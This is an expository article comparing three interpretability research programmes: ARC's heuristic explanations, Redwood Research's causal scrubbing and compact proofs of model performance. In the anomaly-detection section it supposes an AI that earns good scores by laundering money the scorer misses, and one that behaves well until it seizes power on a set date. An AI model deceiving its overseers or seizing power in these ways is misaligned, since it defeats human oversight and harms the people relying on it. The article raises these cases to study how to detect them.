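# The Alignment Research Center's heuristic explanations compared with causal scrubbing and compact proofs

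## What ARC means by a heuristic explanation

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. Training on examples sets the network's weights, the numbers that govern those steps. The intermediate values the network computes on each input are its activations. Anyone who has the weights can look at every activation, but a list of billions of numbers is not much of an explanation by itself. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its outputs, using its weights and activations.

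Interpretability researchers usually produce an account of what some part of a network does, such as copying an earlier word or comparing two numbers. They have lacked an agreed way to tell when such an account explains the network's behaviour. Three research programmes have tried to supply one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning future machine learning systems with human interests, introduced heuristic explanations in 2022. In the same year Redwood Research, another non-profit in AI safety, published causal scrubbing, a test of interpretability hypotheses. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others proposed compact proofs, which turn an account of how a network works into a guaranteed bound on its performance.

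All three programmes start from the question of what counts as explaining a trained network's average score over a distribution of inputs. A function f scores the network on each input. The score might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or it might be the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For example, if a network choosing among ten answers averages 98% accuracy, the explanation has to account for why the average is 98% rather than the roughly 10% expected from random weights.

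ARC's answer is a heuristic explanation, or heuristic argument, which is a best estimate of the average that uses the structure people have identified in the network so far and assumes no other structure. If the estimate rises to 98%, the structure identified so far accounts for the behaviour, but if it stays near 10%, nobody has yet identified the structure that matters. This requires a rule for turning structure into an estimate, and most of ARC's early theoretical work went into looking for one.

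### Estimators and proof verifiers

The rule is modeled on mathematical proof. Logicians can write a program, called a proof verifier, that decides whether a purported proof establishes a statement. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked for a similar program, which they called a heuristic estimator, for uncertain reasoning.

| | Proof verifier | Heuristic estimator |
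|---|---|---|
| Takes in | A formal statement and a purported proof | A formally defined quantity and a set of arguments |
| Returns | "True", "false" or "don't know" | A number, the best estimate given those arguments |
| Before any argument | "Don't know" | A default estimate |
| After a valid argument | The question is closed | The estimate changes, and may change again |

The estimator needs a set of arguments because one argument may undercut another, whereas a single proof is enough to establish a claim. Neither program searches for arguments itself, so an estimate is only as good as the arguments supplied.

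Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any roots are computed, the sensible guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the default estimate for Y is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A calculation showing that the digit for √101 is 5 counts as an argument, and it should move the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty calculations the estimate is 78, the exact answer. In their notation, G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given the set of arguments Π, so G(Y | ∅) = 90.

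### Prime pairs and defeasibility

Digits are easy because they only need adding. Most interesting quantities involve products, and the average of a product depends on how its factors are related. ARC's default is the presumption of independence: until an argument shows a relation between X and Y, estimate

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y].

Presuming that two events are independent means multiplying their probabilities to estimate the chance that both happen. Without information about how two quantities are related, there is no more reason to guess that they rise together than that one rises as the other falls. Mathematicians have long reasoned this way. Christiano and colleagues credit Terence Tao with stating the rule in essentially this form in 2012, and they aimed to make it precise enough for a program to apply.

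ARC illustrates the idea with prime numbers. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Treating "x is prime" and "x+2 is prime" as independent gives an estimate of N/(ln N)² for the number of pairs (x, x+2) up to N in which both numbers are prime. For N = 1,000,000, that is about 5,200 pairs.

Further arguments refine the estimate. Any prime x above 2 is odd, so x+2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes lowers that chance. Together, the known corrections multiply the original estimate by about 1.32, to roughly 6,900. The true count is 8,169. The corrected estimate is still too low mostly because the formula applies the density of primes near one million to smaller numbers, which are prime more often.

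For pairs of primes (x, x+1), the same reasoning again gives a first estimate of about 5,200 below one million, and it assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many. Once we notice that one of any two consecutive numbers is even, the estimate drops to 1, because 2 is the only even prime and so (2, 3) is the only such pair.

The original estimate contained no slip in its arithmetic. It was defeasible, meaning open to being overturned by a further argument, as a valid proof is not. Its "probability 1" covered only chance, the ordinary scatter that might put no twin primes or three of them between 10,000 and 10,100, where the method expects about one. It did not cover the possibility of a relation that nobody had noticed. (Nor does every valid argument bring an estimate closer to the truth, a difficulty that matters when comparing ARC's approach with causal scrubbing.)

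### Means and covariances in a small circuit

A neural network is closer to a long arithmetic calculation than to a question about primes, so Christiano and colleagues also worked with arithmetic circuits, which are sequences of additions and multiplications. In one example with three operations, the inputs z₁ and z₂ are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The circuit computes a = z₁ + z₂ and b = 1 + z₂, then outputs a × b. The problem is to find its average output.

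The simplest method, mean propagation, estimates the mean of each step in the circuit from the means of its inputs. It takes the mean of a sum to be the sum of the means, which is always correct, and the mean of a product to be the product of the means, which relies on the presumption of independence. So a has mean 0, b has mean 1, and the estimate for the output is 0 × 1 = 0.

The true average is 1. Both a and b contain z₂, so they tend to rise and fall together, and mean propagation ignores this. Covariance is the measure of that tendency, and the exact rule for a product is

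E[ab] = E[a] · E[b] + Cov(a, b).

Here Cov(a, b) is the covariance of z₂ with itself, which is its variance, 1, so the corrected estimate is 0 + 1 = 1. Multiplying out the brackets confirms this, because the output is z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂ + z₂² and only the last term has a non-zero mean.

In a longer circuit, updating the covariances after a multiplication requires a further presumption about how three quantities vary jointly. Covariance propagation treats them as jointly normal, so the presumption of independence now applies to triples of quantities rather than pairs.

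The circuit also shows what an "argument" can be. Tracking every covariance in a circuit of n steps takes on the order of n² work. A faster method tracks only the pairs on a supplied list, which serves as the argument, and sets every other covariance to zero. With an empty list, the estimate for this circuit is 0. A list of three pairs is enough to carry the variance of z₂ through to a and b, which changes the estimate to 1. The list is a formal object that a machine can check, and it doesn't have to help people understand the circuit.

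One could also estimate the answer by running the circuit on many random inputs and averaging the results. A program that does this fits the bare definition of a heuristic estimator, and on many problems it is more reliable than propagating means, but Christiano and colleagues do not regard it as explanatory. If a circuit returns 1 on a thousand random inputs, that is strong evidence that it nearly always returns 1, but it doesn't show why. The same test would work equally well on a circuit that someone had deliberately scrambled to make it incomprehensible.

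ARC therefore restricts its interest to what it calls deductive estimators, which work forward from the definition of a quantity. Suppose a calculation shows that one term of a sum is 1 larger than expected. A deductive estimator raises its estimate of the whole sum by 1, while a sampling method also raises its estimate of all the terms it has not computed. ARC acknowledges that it cannot define this distinction formally, which is a gap because much of the claim that these estimates *explain* anything depends on it.

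### The estimator nobody has found

Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant: G(c | Π) = c.
- Estimates are linear: G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π).
- Estimates respect proofs. Anyone with a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above zero, whatever other arguments accompany it.
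- An irrelevant argument leaves the estimate unchanged.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If nothing in Π suggests that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) · G(Y | Π).

The fourth and sixth properties are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "related" for this purpose. ARC knew of no estimator with all six. Its closest candidate, cumulant propagation, extends the circuit method to relations among three or more quantities and lacks only one of the six properties, respect for proofs.

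The method can give a negative estimate for the average of a square, which is impossible. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9, and nobody has computed the covariance of X with Z. The method sets the missing covariance to zero and estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives +0.42, but ARC had no efficient way to make such repairs in general. Rounding negative estimates up to zero would discard the information behind them, and a simple version of that fix also breaks linearity.

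An estimator can satisfy two of the six properties, linearity and respect for proofs, at the same time. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes one for Boolean circuits (circuits of logical operations on 0s and 1s) that collects linear constraints from the arguments and chooses estimates to fit them. But according to the Alignment Research Center's *Research update*, an estimator can satisfy both properties and still behave unreasonably, so some further requirement is needed.

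The 2024 paper on iterated expectations proposed a candidate: an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could, it should already have corrected for them. One formal version, iterated estimation, requires that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever Π′ is part of Π. In the square-root example, an estimator with only the digit of √101 should put its own later estimate, after the digit of √102 arrives, at 90.5, its present figure. Christiano and colleagues found two problems with this. A program might satisfy the equation by treating expressions of this form as a special case, with no improvement in its other estimates. The equation also constrains G only on expressions that contain G's own code, so it gives little help to someone trying to write that code.

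ARC then tried an objective version, accuracy, which requires errors to average zero over a specified distribution of problems and to be uncorrelated with given predictors. Two case studies went badly. In the first, on the average product of several jointly normal variables, ARC proved that accurately combining even simple partial estimates by linear regression is #P-hard, so nobody expects a fast algorithm for it.

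The second concerned the permanent of a matrix, which is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. Regression could combine three natural estimates of the permanent, but the result was sometimes negative for matrices with no negative entries, such as a 3-by-3 matrix with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A more natural combination of the three avoided negative answers but failed the accuracy test. ARC concluded that accuracy was unlikely to succeed as a formalisation, and left open what should replace it.

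ARC's definition of an explanation refers to a program that does not yet exist in general form, though there are working methods for particular circuits and a list of things a general method should do. By the time the paper appeared, ARC had mostly turned to a related approach, modelling the statistical distribution of a network's activations directly.

### What the explanations are for

Roughly, ARC's view is that an estimator given no arguments about a neural network should treat the network's weights as random, and so predict a high loss. Adding arguments about the network's real structure lowers the estimate towards the low loss that the network actually achieves. A set of arguments that lowers the estimate all the way to that loss explains why the network performs well on its training inputs.

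ARC hopes to use such a set of arguments to notice when a network behaves normally for an abnormal reason, a task it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. Suppose a network that manages someone's money scores well in training because it makes sound investments, but later scores well on a new input by laundering money in a way that the scoring function misses. The score alone doesn't show the difference, but an estimator given only the arguments that explained the training performance should predict a poor score on the new input. The mismatch between the estimate and the actual score would flag the anomaly.

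In a 2023 interview, Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, about an AI that checks the date every day and plans to seize power on day 50. Filan asked what would count as an anomaly, since the AI's reasoning on day 50 is the same as on every other day. Xu replied that if training stopped at day 40, any explanation of the AI's good behaviour must include the step "this check always comes out the same way", which fails on day 50. He conceded that the same rule could flag harmless novelties, such as a network seeing the year 2024 for the first time. How to detect dangerous changes without constantly flagging harmless ones is unresolved. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's more recent account of the Alignment Research Center's agenda, says that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture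 and that work on it is mostly set aside for now.

The other main application, estimating the probability of rare failures, has become central. Some failures may be catastrophic but too rare to appear in any feasible number of tests. Sampling is impractical for such small probabilities, since distinguishing 2⁻²⁵⁶ from 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples. An estimate based on the network's structure doesn't have this limit. In its first empirical paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs*, ARC studied a simple version of the problem, the chance that a language model's top choice is a particular word or word fragment.

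ARC eventually plans to use what a network has learned to estimate the probability that it will behave catastrophically, and then train the network to reduce that probability. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, the organisation's returning executive director says this plan depends on two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable. The director thinks the first is very likely true and gives the second less than even odds. The director also gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

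## Causal scrubbing and how it relates to heuristic explanations

Causal scrubbing is a complete algorithm that researchers have run on small real networks, whereas ARC has no general heuristic estimator. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced the method to replace the ad hoc checks then common in interpretability. Researchers would typically switch off the part of a network that seemed to matter, confirm that performance fell, and rely on judgement for the rest. Causal scrubbing derives the whole experiment mechanically from a written hypothesis and returns a single number.

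A hypothesis about how a network works implies that some changes to its activations won't affect its behavior. For example, if a component only computes whether a number is above 3, then replacing its activation on a 5 with its activation on an 8 should make no difference. Causal scrubbing makes as many such swaps as the hypothesis permits, all in the same run, and measures how much the network's performance changes.

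### Two graphs and a map

As in ARC's work, the quantity to explain is the average of a function f over a dataset D. A hypothesis about it is a triple (G, I, c):

- G is a computational graph, a diagram of calculation steps joined by arrows, which computes f exactly on every input in D. It contains the network and usually the loss function as well. (G is a graph here, not ARC's estimator.)
- I is a simpler graph, the interpretation. Its steps are things a person might name, such as "is the first number above 3?"
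- c is a map from the steps of I to the steps of G. No two steps of I share a step of G, and every arrow in I needs a matching arrow in G. The input maps to the input and the output to the output.

Any step of G that c leaves out is unimportant under the hypothesis. Researchers may redraw G in any way that still computes f. For instance, they can split an activation into a predicted value and a remainder, and hypothesise that only the predicted value matters.

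The map c doesn't translate values in I into activations in G. Causal scrubbing therefore tests the weaker claim that inputs that give the same value at a step of I are interchangeable at the matching step of G.

### The algorithm, step by step

Take a network that receives three numbers and has to match a true/false label. Under the hypothesis, step A computes whether the first number is above 3, step B does the same for the second number, and step D computes whether at least one of them is. The third number and another step, C, are unimportant. One scrubbed run goes like this:

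1. Draw a reference input from the dataset, say (5, 6, 7) with the label "true". Keep the label for scoring.
2. Start at the output, which needs an activation from D. The reference input has at least one of its first two numbers above 3, so draw a random input that does too, say (1, 9, 2).
3. Build D's activation from further swaps. For A, draw an input that agrees with (1, 9, 2) in having a first number of 3 or less, say (2, 7, 5). For B, draw one whose second number is above 3, say (0, 4, 8).
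4. For C, draw any input at all, say (6, 1, 3), and use C's activation on it.
5. Continue back to the input. A keeps its first number, 2, but takes the other two numbers from a random input. B keeps its second number, 4, and takes the rest at random.
6. Run D on these activations of A, B and C, and compute the loss against the label "true".

If the hypothesis is right, D receives a "no" from A and a "yes" from B, and the network still outputs "true". If A actually depended on the second number, the random replacement would corrupt its activation and the loss would tend to rise. The scrubbed expectation is the average over many reference inputs, and the gap between it and the true average measures how inaccurate the hypothesis is.

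Unimportant inputs to the same step all come from one random draw. Otherwise, the result would depend on how finely someone had divided the graph.

Resampling ablation replaces an activation with the one from another input. Researchers had more often set activations to zero or to their average. Redwood Research objects that both alternatives can put the network in a state that never occurs in practice, and remove variation the network may rely on. Suppose a network normally uses modules M1 and M2, but has learned to fall back on M3 whenever M2 outputs zero. Setting M2 to zero would make M2 look useless. Using M2's activation from a different input would expose the network's dependence on it, because M2 would then pass on plausible but wrong information.

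### The 2022 results

To put hypotheses on a common scale, the researchers reported the percentage of loss recovered:

100% × (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_network).

L_random is the network's average loss after the correct labels are shuffled, so that they are unrelated to its answers. A hypothesis scores 100% if scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged, and 0% if the average loss after scrubbing equals L_random. Scores can fall outside this range.

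The first test was a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained to decide whether a string of parentheses balances. The basic hypothesis was about three attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the string. It was that two of them check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before its partner opens. When the hypothesis also specified how the first two heads get their information, the loss recovered was 88%. When it specified this for the third head instead, the score was 84%. Specifying both lowered the score to 72%, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps. Testing this full version mixed activations from up to 51 different inputs in one run.

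The full hypothesis's score of "72% recovered" doesn't mean that the researchers explained 72% of the network. The original network's loss was 0.0003, and the scrubbed loss under this hypothesis was 1.22. Since 26% of the strings were balanced, a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.573, or about 87% on the same scale. The scrubbed network does worse than this partly because it remains very confident, so its mistakes add a lot to the loss. The researchers still thought the explanation was meaningful.

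The second test concerned induction heads, which help a language model continue a repeated sequence. After seeing "A B", the model predicts B the next time A appears. In a two-layer model, the standard account of these heads recovered only 35% of the loss. The researchers then let the heads match on three consecutive tokens (words or word fragments) instead of one, opened further paths from the first layer, and treated three first-layer heads as a special case. These changes raised the figure to 86%. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the detailed write-up, describes the final hypotheses as neither fully specific nor fully understandable to humans. The gain also came largely from letting more information through, which tends to make the test easier to pass.

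### What it shares with ARC's approach

Redwood Research credits ARC's work on heuristic explanations as a strong influence on causal scrubbing, which it describes as a form of defeasible reasoning. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, more modestly presents the method as a way to evaluate particular considerations rather than to explain a network automatically.

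Causal scrubbing and heuristic explanations are also connected mathematically, through maximum entropy. The maximum-entropy distribution under a set of constraints is the most spread-out distribution that satisfies them, so it adds as little as possible beyond them. In a scrubbed run, each path through the graph gets its own copy of the input. Scrubbing provably draws these copies jointly from the maximum-entropy distribution under the single constraint that the values entering each step of the interpretation have the same joint distribution as they do on ordinary data.

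The proof works back from the output. At a given step, let X be the values going in, Y the value coming out, and Z the values on other branches. Because X determines Y,

H(X, Z) = H(Y, Z) + H(X) − H(Y) − M(X; Z | Y),

where H is entropy and M(X; Z | Y) is the information that X and Z share beyond what Y carries. The constraint fixes H(X) and H(Y), and the previous stage of the proof has already shown H(Y, Z) to be as large as possible. Scrubbing draws X using only Y, so M is zero, its smallest possible value. H(X, Z) is therefore as large as possible too, and the argument can move back another step.

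In the simplest case, the maximum-entropy principle gives the presumption of independence. If we know only how X and Z are distributed separately, the maximum-entropy guess is that they are independent. Christiano and colleagues also appeal to the principle to treat quantities as jointly normal in covariance propagation, and to fill in a missing covariance as 0.81 instead of zero. But they don't adopt it as a general rule. They show that no maximum-entropy distribution fits the known facts about one quantity with mean 0, variance 1 and very heavy tails.

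In 2022, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* called causal scrubbing a plausible formalisation of "explanation" that could play the same role as heuristic explanations in ARC's plan for catching networks that behave normally for abnormal reasons. ARC expected the two approaches to meet similar difficulties. For example, neither comes with a general way to find explanations, and ARC thought there was a good chance that finding them would prove impossible under any plan.

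### A test score instead of an estimate

Researchers measure a scrubbed expectation by running the network, or pieces of it, on data, whereas ARC wants to deduce the answer from the weights. The contrast is clearest when a hypothesis says that everything matters and allows no swaps. Such a hypothesis always recovers 100% of the loss, because scrubbing then amounts to averaging f over the dataset, which Christiano and colleagues don't count as an explanation. A high score is therefore informative only if the hypothesis also rules a lot out, and the researchers who developed causal scrubbing had no settled way to reward that. Sampling also makes scrubbing a poor tool for estimating the probability of very rare failures, which ARC wants to do.

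One tentative proposal, which does not represent ARC's views, treats causal scrubbing as a heuristic estimator. By default, every path through the network gets its own random input, so the output is independent of the label. An argument sorts the paths into groups that each share an input, and one special group receives the real input. Further arguments can then move the estimate away from this uninformed default, much as pointing out covariances does in ARC's circuits.

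The recasting allows a rough comparison of how much computation each method needs. Passing means and covariances forward through a network of n layers takes n steps and no sampled data. Scrubbing takes up to |D| × T × n × N layer computations, where |D| is the size of the dataset, T is the number of paths and N is the number of redraws per input. For a three-layer network with 51 paths, 10,000 inputs and one redraw, this is about 1.5 million layer computations, compared with three steps for propagation. These figures overstate the difference, since updating a table of covariances takes more computation than running a layer once. But T can grow exponentially with depth, a problem Redwood Research knew about.

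Causal scrubbing has a practical advantage for anomaly detection, which requires judging a single new input. Researchers can make the same swaps on the new input and measure the loss. Covariance propagation describes a whole distribution, so applying it to one input requires additional theory.

### How a false hypothesis can score well

Causal scrubbing can't separate two features that always occur together in the dataset, and it can't test a swap if no other input in the dataset has the required property. It also requires exact agreement, so it can't swap inputs that give nearly equal values of a continuous quantity. These limits mostly leave a hypothesis untested or only partly right. More seriously, ignoring a relation inside the network can make the network perform better.

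Suppose a network's output contains a random error e with variance v, and a hypothesis splits this error into two halves, each e/2, which scrubbing draws from different inputs. Each half has variance v/4, so their sum has variance v/2. The scrubbed network is therefore less noisy than the real one, which can hide a loss of performance caused by a mistake elsewhere in the hypothesis.

The researchers also invented a guessing game in which the effect is much larger. The network is given a number and a mode, EASY or HARD, each half the time. It must give the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the network cannot compute. In EASY mode, a correct guess scores 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In HARD mode, a correct guess scores 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The best policy is to guess in EASY mode, which averages 0.5 points,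 and to say "I don't know" in HARD mode, where guessing would average −5.

Scrubbing can also test the false hypothesis that the network outputs its guess in EASY mode and the *correct* answer in HARD mode. It replaces each input with a random one that has the same value under this hypothesis. If the network guesses 0 and 1 equally often, half the replacements for a HARD input whose correct answer is 1 are other HARD inputs, on which the network outputs "I don't know". The other half are EASY inputs on which it guessed 1. That guess is correct for the original input and earns 10 points, so HARD inputs now average 5. On EASY inputs, half the guesses turn into "I don't know" and the average falls to 0.25.

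| | Real network | Scrubbed network |
|---|---|---|
| EASY | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| HARD | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 0.25 | 2.625 |

The correct hash bits came from the interpretation graph, which can compute things the network cannot, and scrubbing leaked them into the score. Anyone comparing 2.625 with 0.25 would see that something was wrong. But in a larger hypothesis, a spurious gain like this could roughly cancel a real loss, so that the total looks right.

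ARC's estimators have a related weakness, even when every argument is valid. Christiano and colleagues consider a sum A + B + C in which each term is either +1 or −1. The default estimate is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises it to 1, but if B and C both happen to be −1, the true sum is −1 and the error has grown from 1 to 2. Someone could deliberately skew the estimate by presenting only the terms whose sign is opposite to that of the true sum. The result in both programmes depends on which facts the proposer mentions, although the scrubbing hypothesis was false and the misleading argument about A is true.

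The proposed remedy for causal scrubbing is to let an adversary add detail to the hypothesis. Causal scrubbing's developers credit this idea largely to ARC. The combined hypothesis permits a swap only if both the original and the addition permit it, and the original passes if no addition changes its score much. In the guessing game, the adversary would add that the mode matters. Swaps would then be allowed only between two HARD inputs or two EASY inputs, and the scrubbed average would return to 0.25.

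This works when the proposer and the adversary draw the network's graph G in compatible ways. But either may redraw G as any equivalent computation, and nobody had a general way to combine two hypotheses built on incompatible graphs. The authors called this a serious problem because redrawing the graph is so useful in practice. They said ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for some time without solving it.

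Christiano and colleagues also give a reason not to expect too much from adversaries. Suppose a sum has 300 terms, of which 100 are +2 and 200 are −1, for a total of 0. Two debaters take turns revealing one term each, one to raise the estimate and the other to lower it. After 100 turns each, the estimate is 200 − 100 = +100. With a finite sum, the second debater eventually catches up. ARC's version uses an infinite sum with shrinking terms, in which the true total is finite but the estimate grows without limit. ARC suspects that only badly behaved quantities produce errors this severe, but it has no precise account of which quantities those are.

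### The authors' later verdict

A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, wrote in a comment on Redwood Research's post that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," he wrote. He would have been inclined to accept a hypothesis that scored 95% as basically correct. He couldn't tell whether explanations with the scores the team had found were good enough for AI safety work or too incomplete to be useful.

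In a later review, Shlegeris still called causal scrubbing a solid intellectual contribution and its metric the most reasonable one available "by a pretty large margin". He thought it was valuable mainly for its negative results, which had helped persuade his team to give up interpretability research, a decision he was glad of. He believed few people had built on the method because it was annoying to implement and made explanations look bad, and because researchers put little effort into checking whether their explanations were faithful. He doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of anything larger than a toy network, and suggested judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks instead.

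A co-author agreed with much of this but thought Shlegeris had understated the later uses. The co-author had used a separate version of the test to check published accounts of how small networks do modular arithmetic, and found that the accounts held up quite well. Other researchers used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability challenges. Causal scrubbing also helped inspire ACDC, a program that searches a network for the components behind a behaviour, whereas causal scrubbing needs a hypothesis to start from.

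The most closely related work is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) develops as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Like causal scrubbing, it swaps activations between inputs, but it also changes the corresponding values in the interpretation and checks that the network's output changes to match. Causal scrubbing checks only that performance holds up under swaps that should be harmless if the interpretation is correct.

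## Compact proofs and ARC's case against proof as the standard

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes using an interpretation of a network to prove that its average performance is at least some number b. If the interpretation is wrong, b comes out low, but it is still a true lower bound. In causal scrubbing, by contrast, a false hypothesis can earn a good score, as the guessing game showed.

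### The proof template

The quantity to explain is again the network's average score over a distribution of inputs. The proof has two parts:

- C is a computation that takes a network's weights and returns a number.
- Q is a mathematical argument that, whatever the weights are, the number C returns never exceeds the true average score.

Running C on a particular network produces b. The researchers write Q once for a whole family of networks, and it is short compared with the weights, so they measure the length of a proof by the cost of running C. They measure its tightness by dividing b by the true average. The time someone spends studying the network to find the proof doesn't count towards its length. (Strictly, Q is about exact arithmetic, and the researchers left the rounding errors of real computers to later work.)

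Two proofs require no understanding of the network. C can return 0 for every network, which is always a valid lower bound on accuracy, or it can run the network on every input and return the exact accuracy. Proofs in between can also require no understanding. For example, running a perfectly accurate network on half the inputs and counting the rest as wrong proves at least 50% accuracy with half the computation. An interpretation is useful only if it beats this baseline. The claim that everything in the network matters gets a perfect score in causal scrubbing, but here it corresponds to checking every input, which makes the proof long.

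### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

The main test case was a very small transformer that receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP layers, the non-linear layers that usually follow attention. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points. The copies had an average accuracy of 0.9992 over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

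The copies all work in much the same way. From the last position, the attention head attends to all four numbers, giving more attention to larger ones. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 50 gets roughly 480 times as much attention as 45. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. A direct path also carries the last number to the output, but this path and the order of the numbers have little effect.

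The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, which use this account to different degrees. Three of them show the pattern:

| Proof | Operations | Average bound on accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 0.702 | 2¹³ |

The brute-force proof treats the network as a black box and checks every input.

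The cubic proof is named for its number of cases, which grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (64 here) instead of its fourth power. It relies on little more than the fact that the network gets the answer by attending to one number, so everything else is interference. Take the input (10, 30, 50, 20). The head outputs a weighted average of what it copies from each position, so if neither 10 alone nor 30 alone can change the network's answer from 50, a mixture of them can't either. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs such as (10, 10, 50, 20) and (30, 30, 50, 20), which contain the maximum, the last number and at most one other value. It also assumes the least favourable ordering of the numbers. If a check fails, every input that depends on it counts as wrong, even if the network gets it right. The method lowers the accuracy that can be proved by about five percentage points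 and cuts the computation by a factor of about four million.

The saving in computation grows with the number of inputs. For networks that find the largest of twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the cubic proof gave an average bound of 0.884 in under two minutes.

The sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of maximum, last number and distractor, because that would take too much computation. It also relies on the fact that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on the last number in the input. If the maximum is 50, the proof might treat all distractors up to 45 as a single case and assume that the head copies the most harmful of them. Similarly, it assumes the worst contribution from the direct path instead of checking every pair of last number and maximum.

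These separate worst cases may be unable to occur together. Suppose two terms depend on the same number y, which has two possible values. The terms equal 10 and 0 for one value of y, and 0 and 10 for the other. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives 0. The researchers reduced this loss by moving the average part of one term into the other before taking minimums. Without that step, the sub-cubic bound falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

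### Measuring how much a proof explains

Unexplained dimensionality counts the values that a proof takes from the network without explaining them. For brute force, this is 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof replaces them with a few tables, with 12,800 entries in total (about 2¹⁴), that describe how much attention each number gets and what the network does with it. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which Gross and colleagues took as suggestive evidence that short proofs need understanding.

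But the shorter proofs, which seem to reflect more understanding of the network, also had worse bounds. The researchers attribute this to interpretations being lossy compressions of the network. A proof that relies on more of the interpretation discards more detail, which worsens the bound unless the interpretation is very accurate. A fair test of whether understanding improves the bound therefore compares proofs of the same length.

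They made this comparison using the table of attention scores. According to the interpretation, only the size of the attended number matters, which would make the table "rank one", meaning that a single pattern generates all of it. In the trained networks, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, though this ratio varies between copies. Networks whose tables were closer to rank one got tighter bounds from the same proof. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, tightness rose by about four percentage points for each increase of 200 in the ratio, which accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness between networks. This supports the claim that faithful interpretations give better bounds, though only for one feature of one kind of toy network.

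In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) value compact proofs because they measure both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, whatever method produced it. Jaburi also co-wrote one of the later compact-proof studies, so their assessment is not independent.

### Structureless noise

Causal scrubbing replaces the unexplained parts of a network with activations from other inputs, while a proof sets them to the values that most harm performance. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. If the network's output is still correct, no other values could have made it wrong.

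Worst-case bounds become very loose when a network contains many small leftover errors. Suppose that 100 errors of size 0.01 add up in an output. In the worst case they all have the same sign and total 1. If their signs are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. With 10,000 such errors, the worst case is 100 and the typical total is about 1. The gap widens as larger networks add more errors.

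The researchers ran into this problem when they tried to shorten the proof further. The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices. After removing the main pattern from each, they were left with small, apparently random numbers, which they call structureless noise. Multiplying the matrices out shows that the noise stays small, but a shorter proof has to avoid that multiplication. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides from a talk on the work, puts the largest difference the noise can make within a row of the table at about 1.8 when calculated exactly. The method that needs the least computation, which bounds the matrices one at a time, gives about 97, which is too loose for the final guarantee to be of any use.

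Multiplying four matrices takes little compute, but most networks have non-linear steps between their matrices, and then the only obvious way to find out how the errors combine is to run the network on every input. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

The three programmes differ most clearly in what they do with this unexplained remainder:

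| | Treatment of the remainder | Result for the 100 errors | If the errors all point the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing | Take values from other inputs | Typically about 0.1 | The total is 1 if the errors are swapped together, but separate swaps can hide the pattern |
| Compact proof | Assume the most harmful values | 1 | The bound already allows for it |
| Heuristic explanation | Presume no relation between the errors | Typically about 0.1 | The estimate is wrong until someone points out the pattern |

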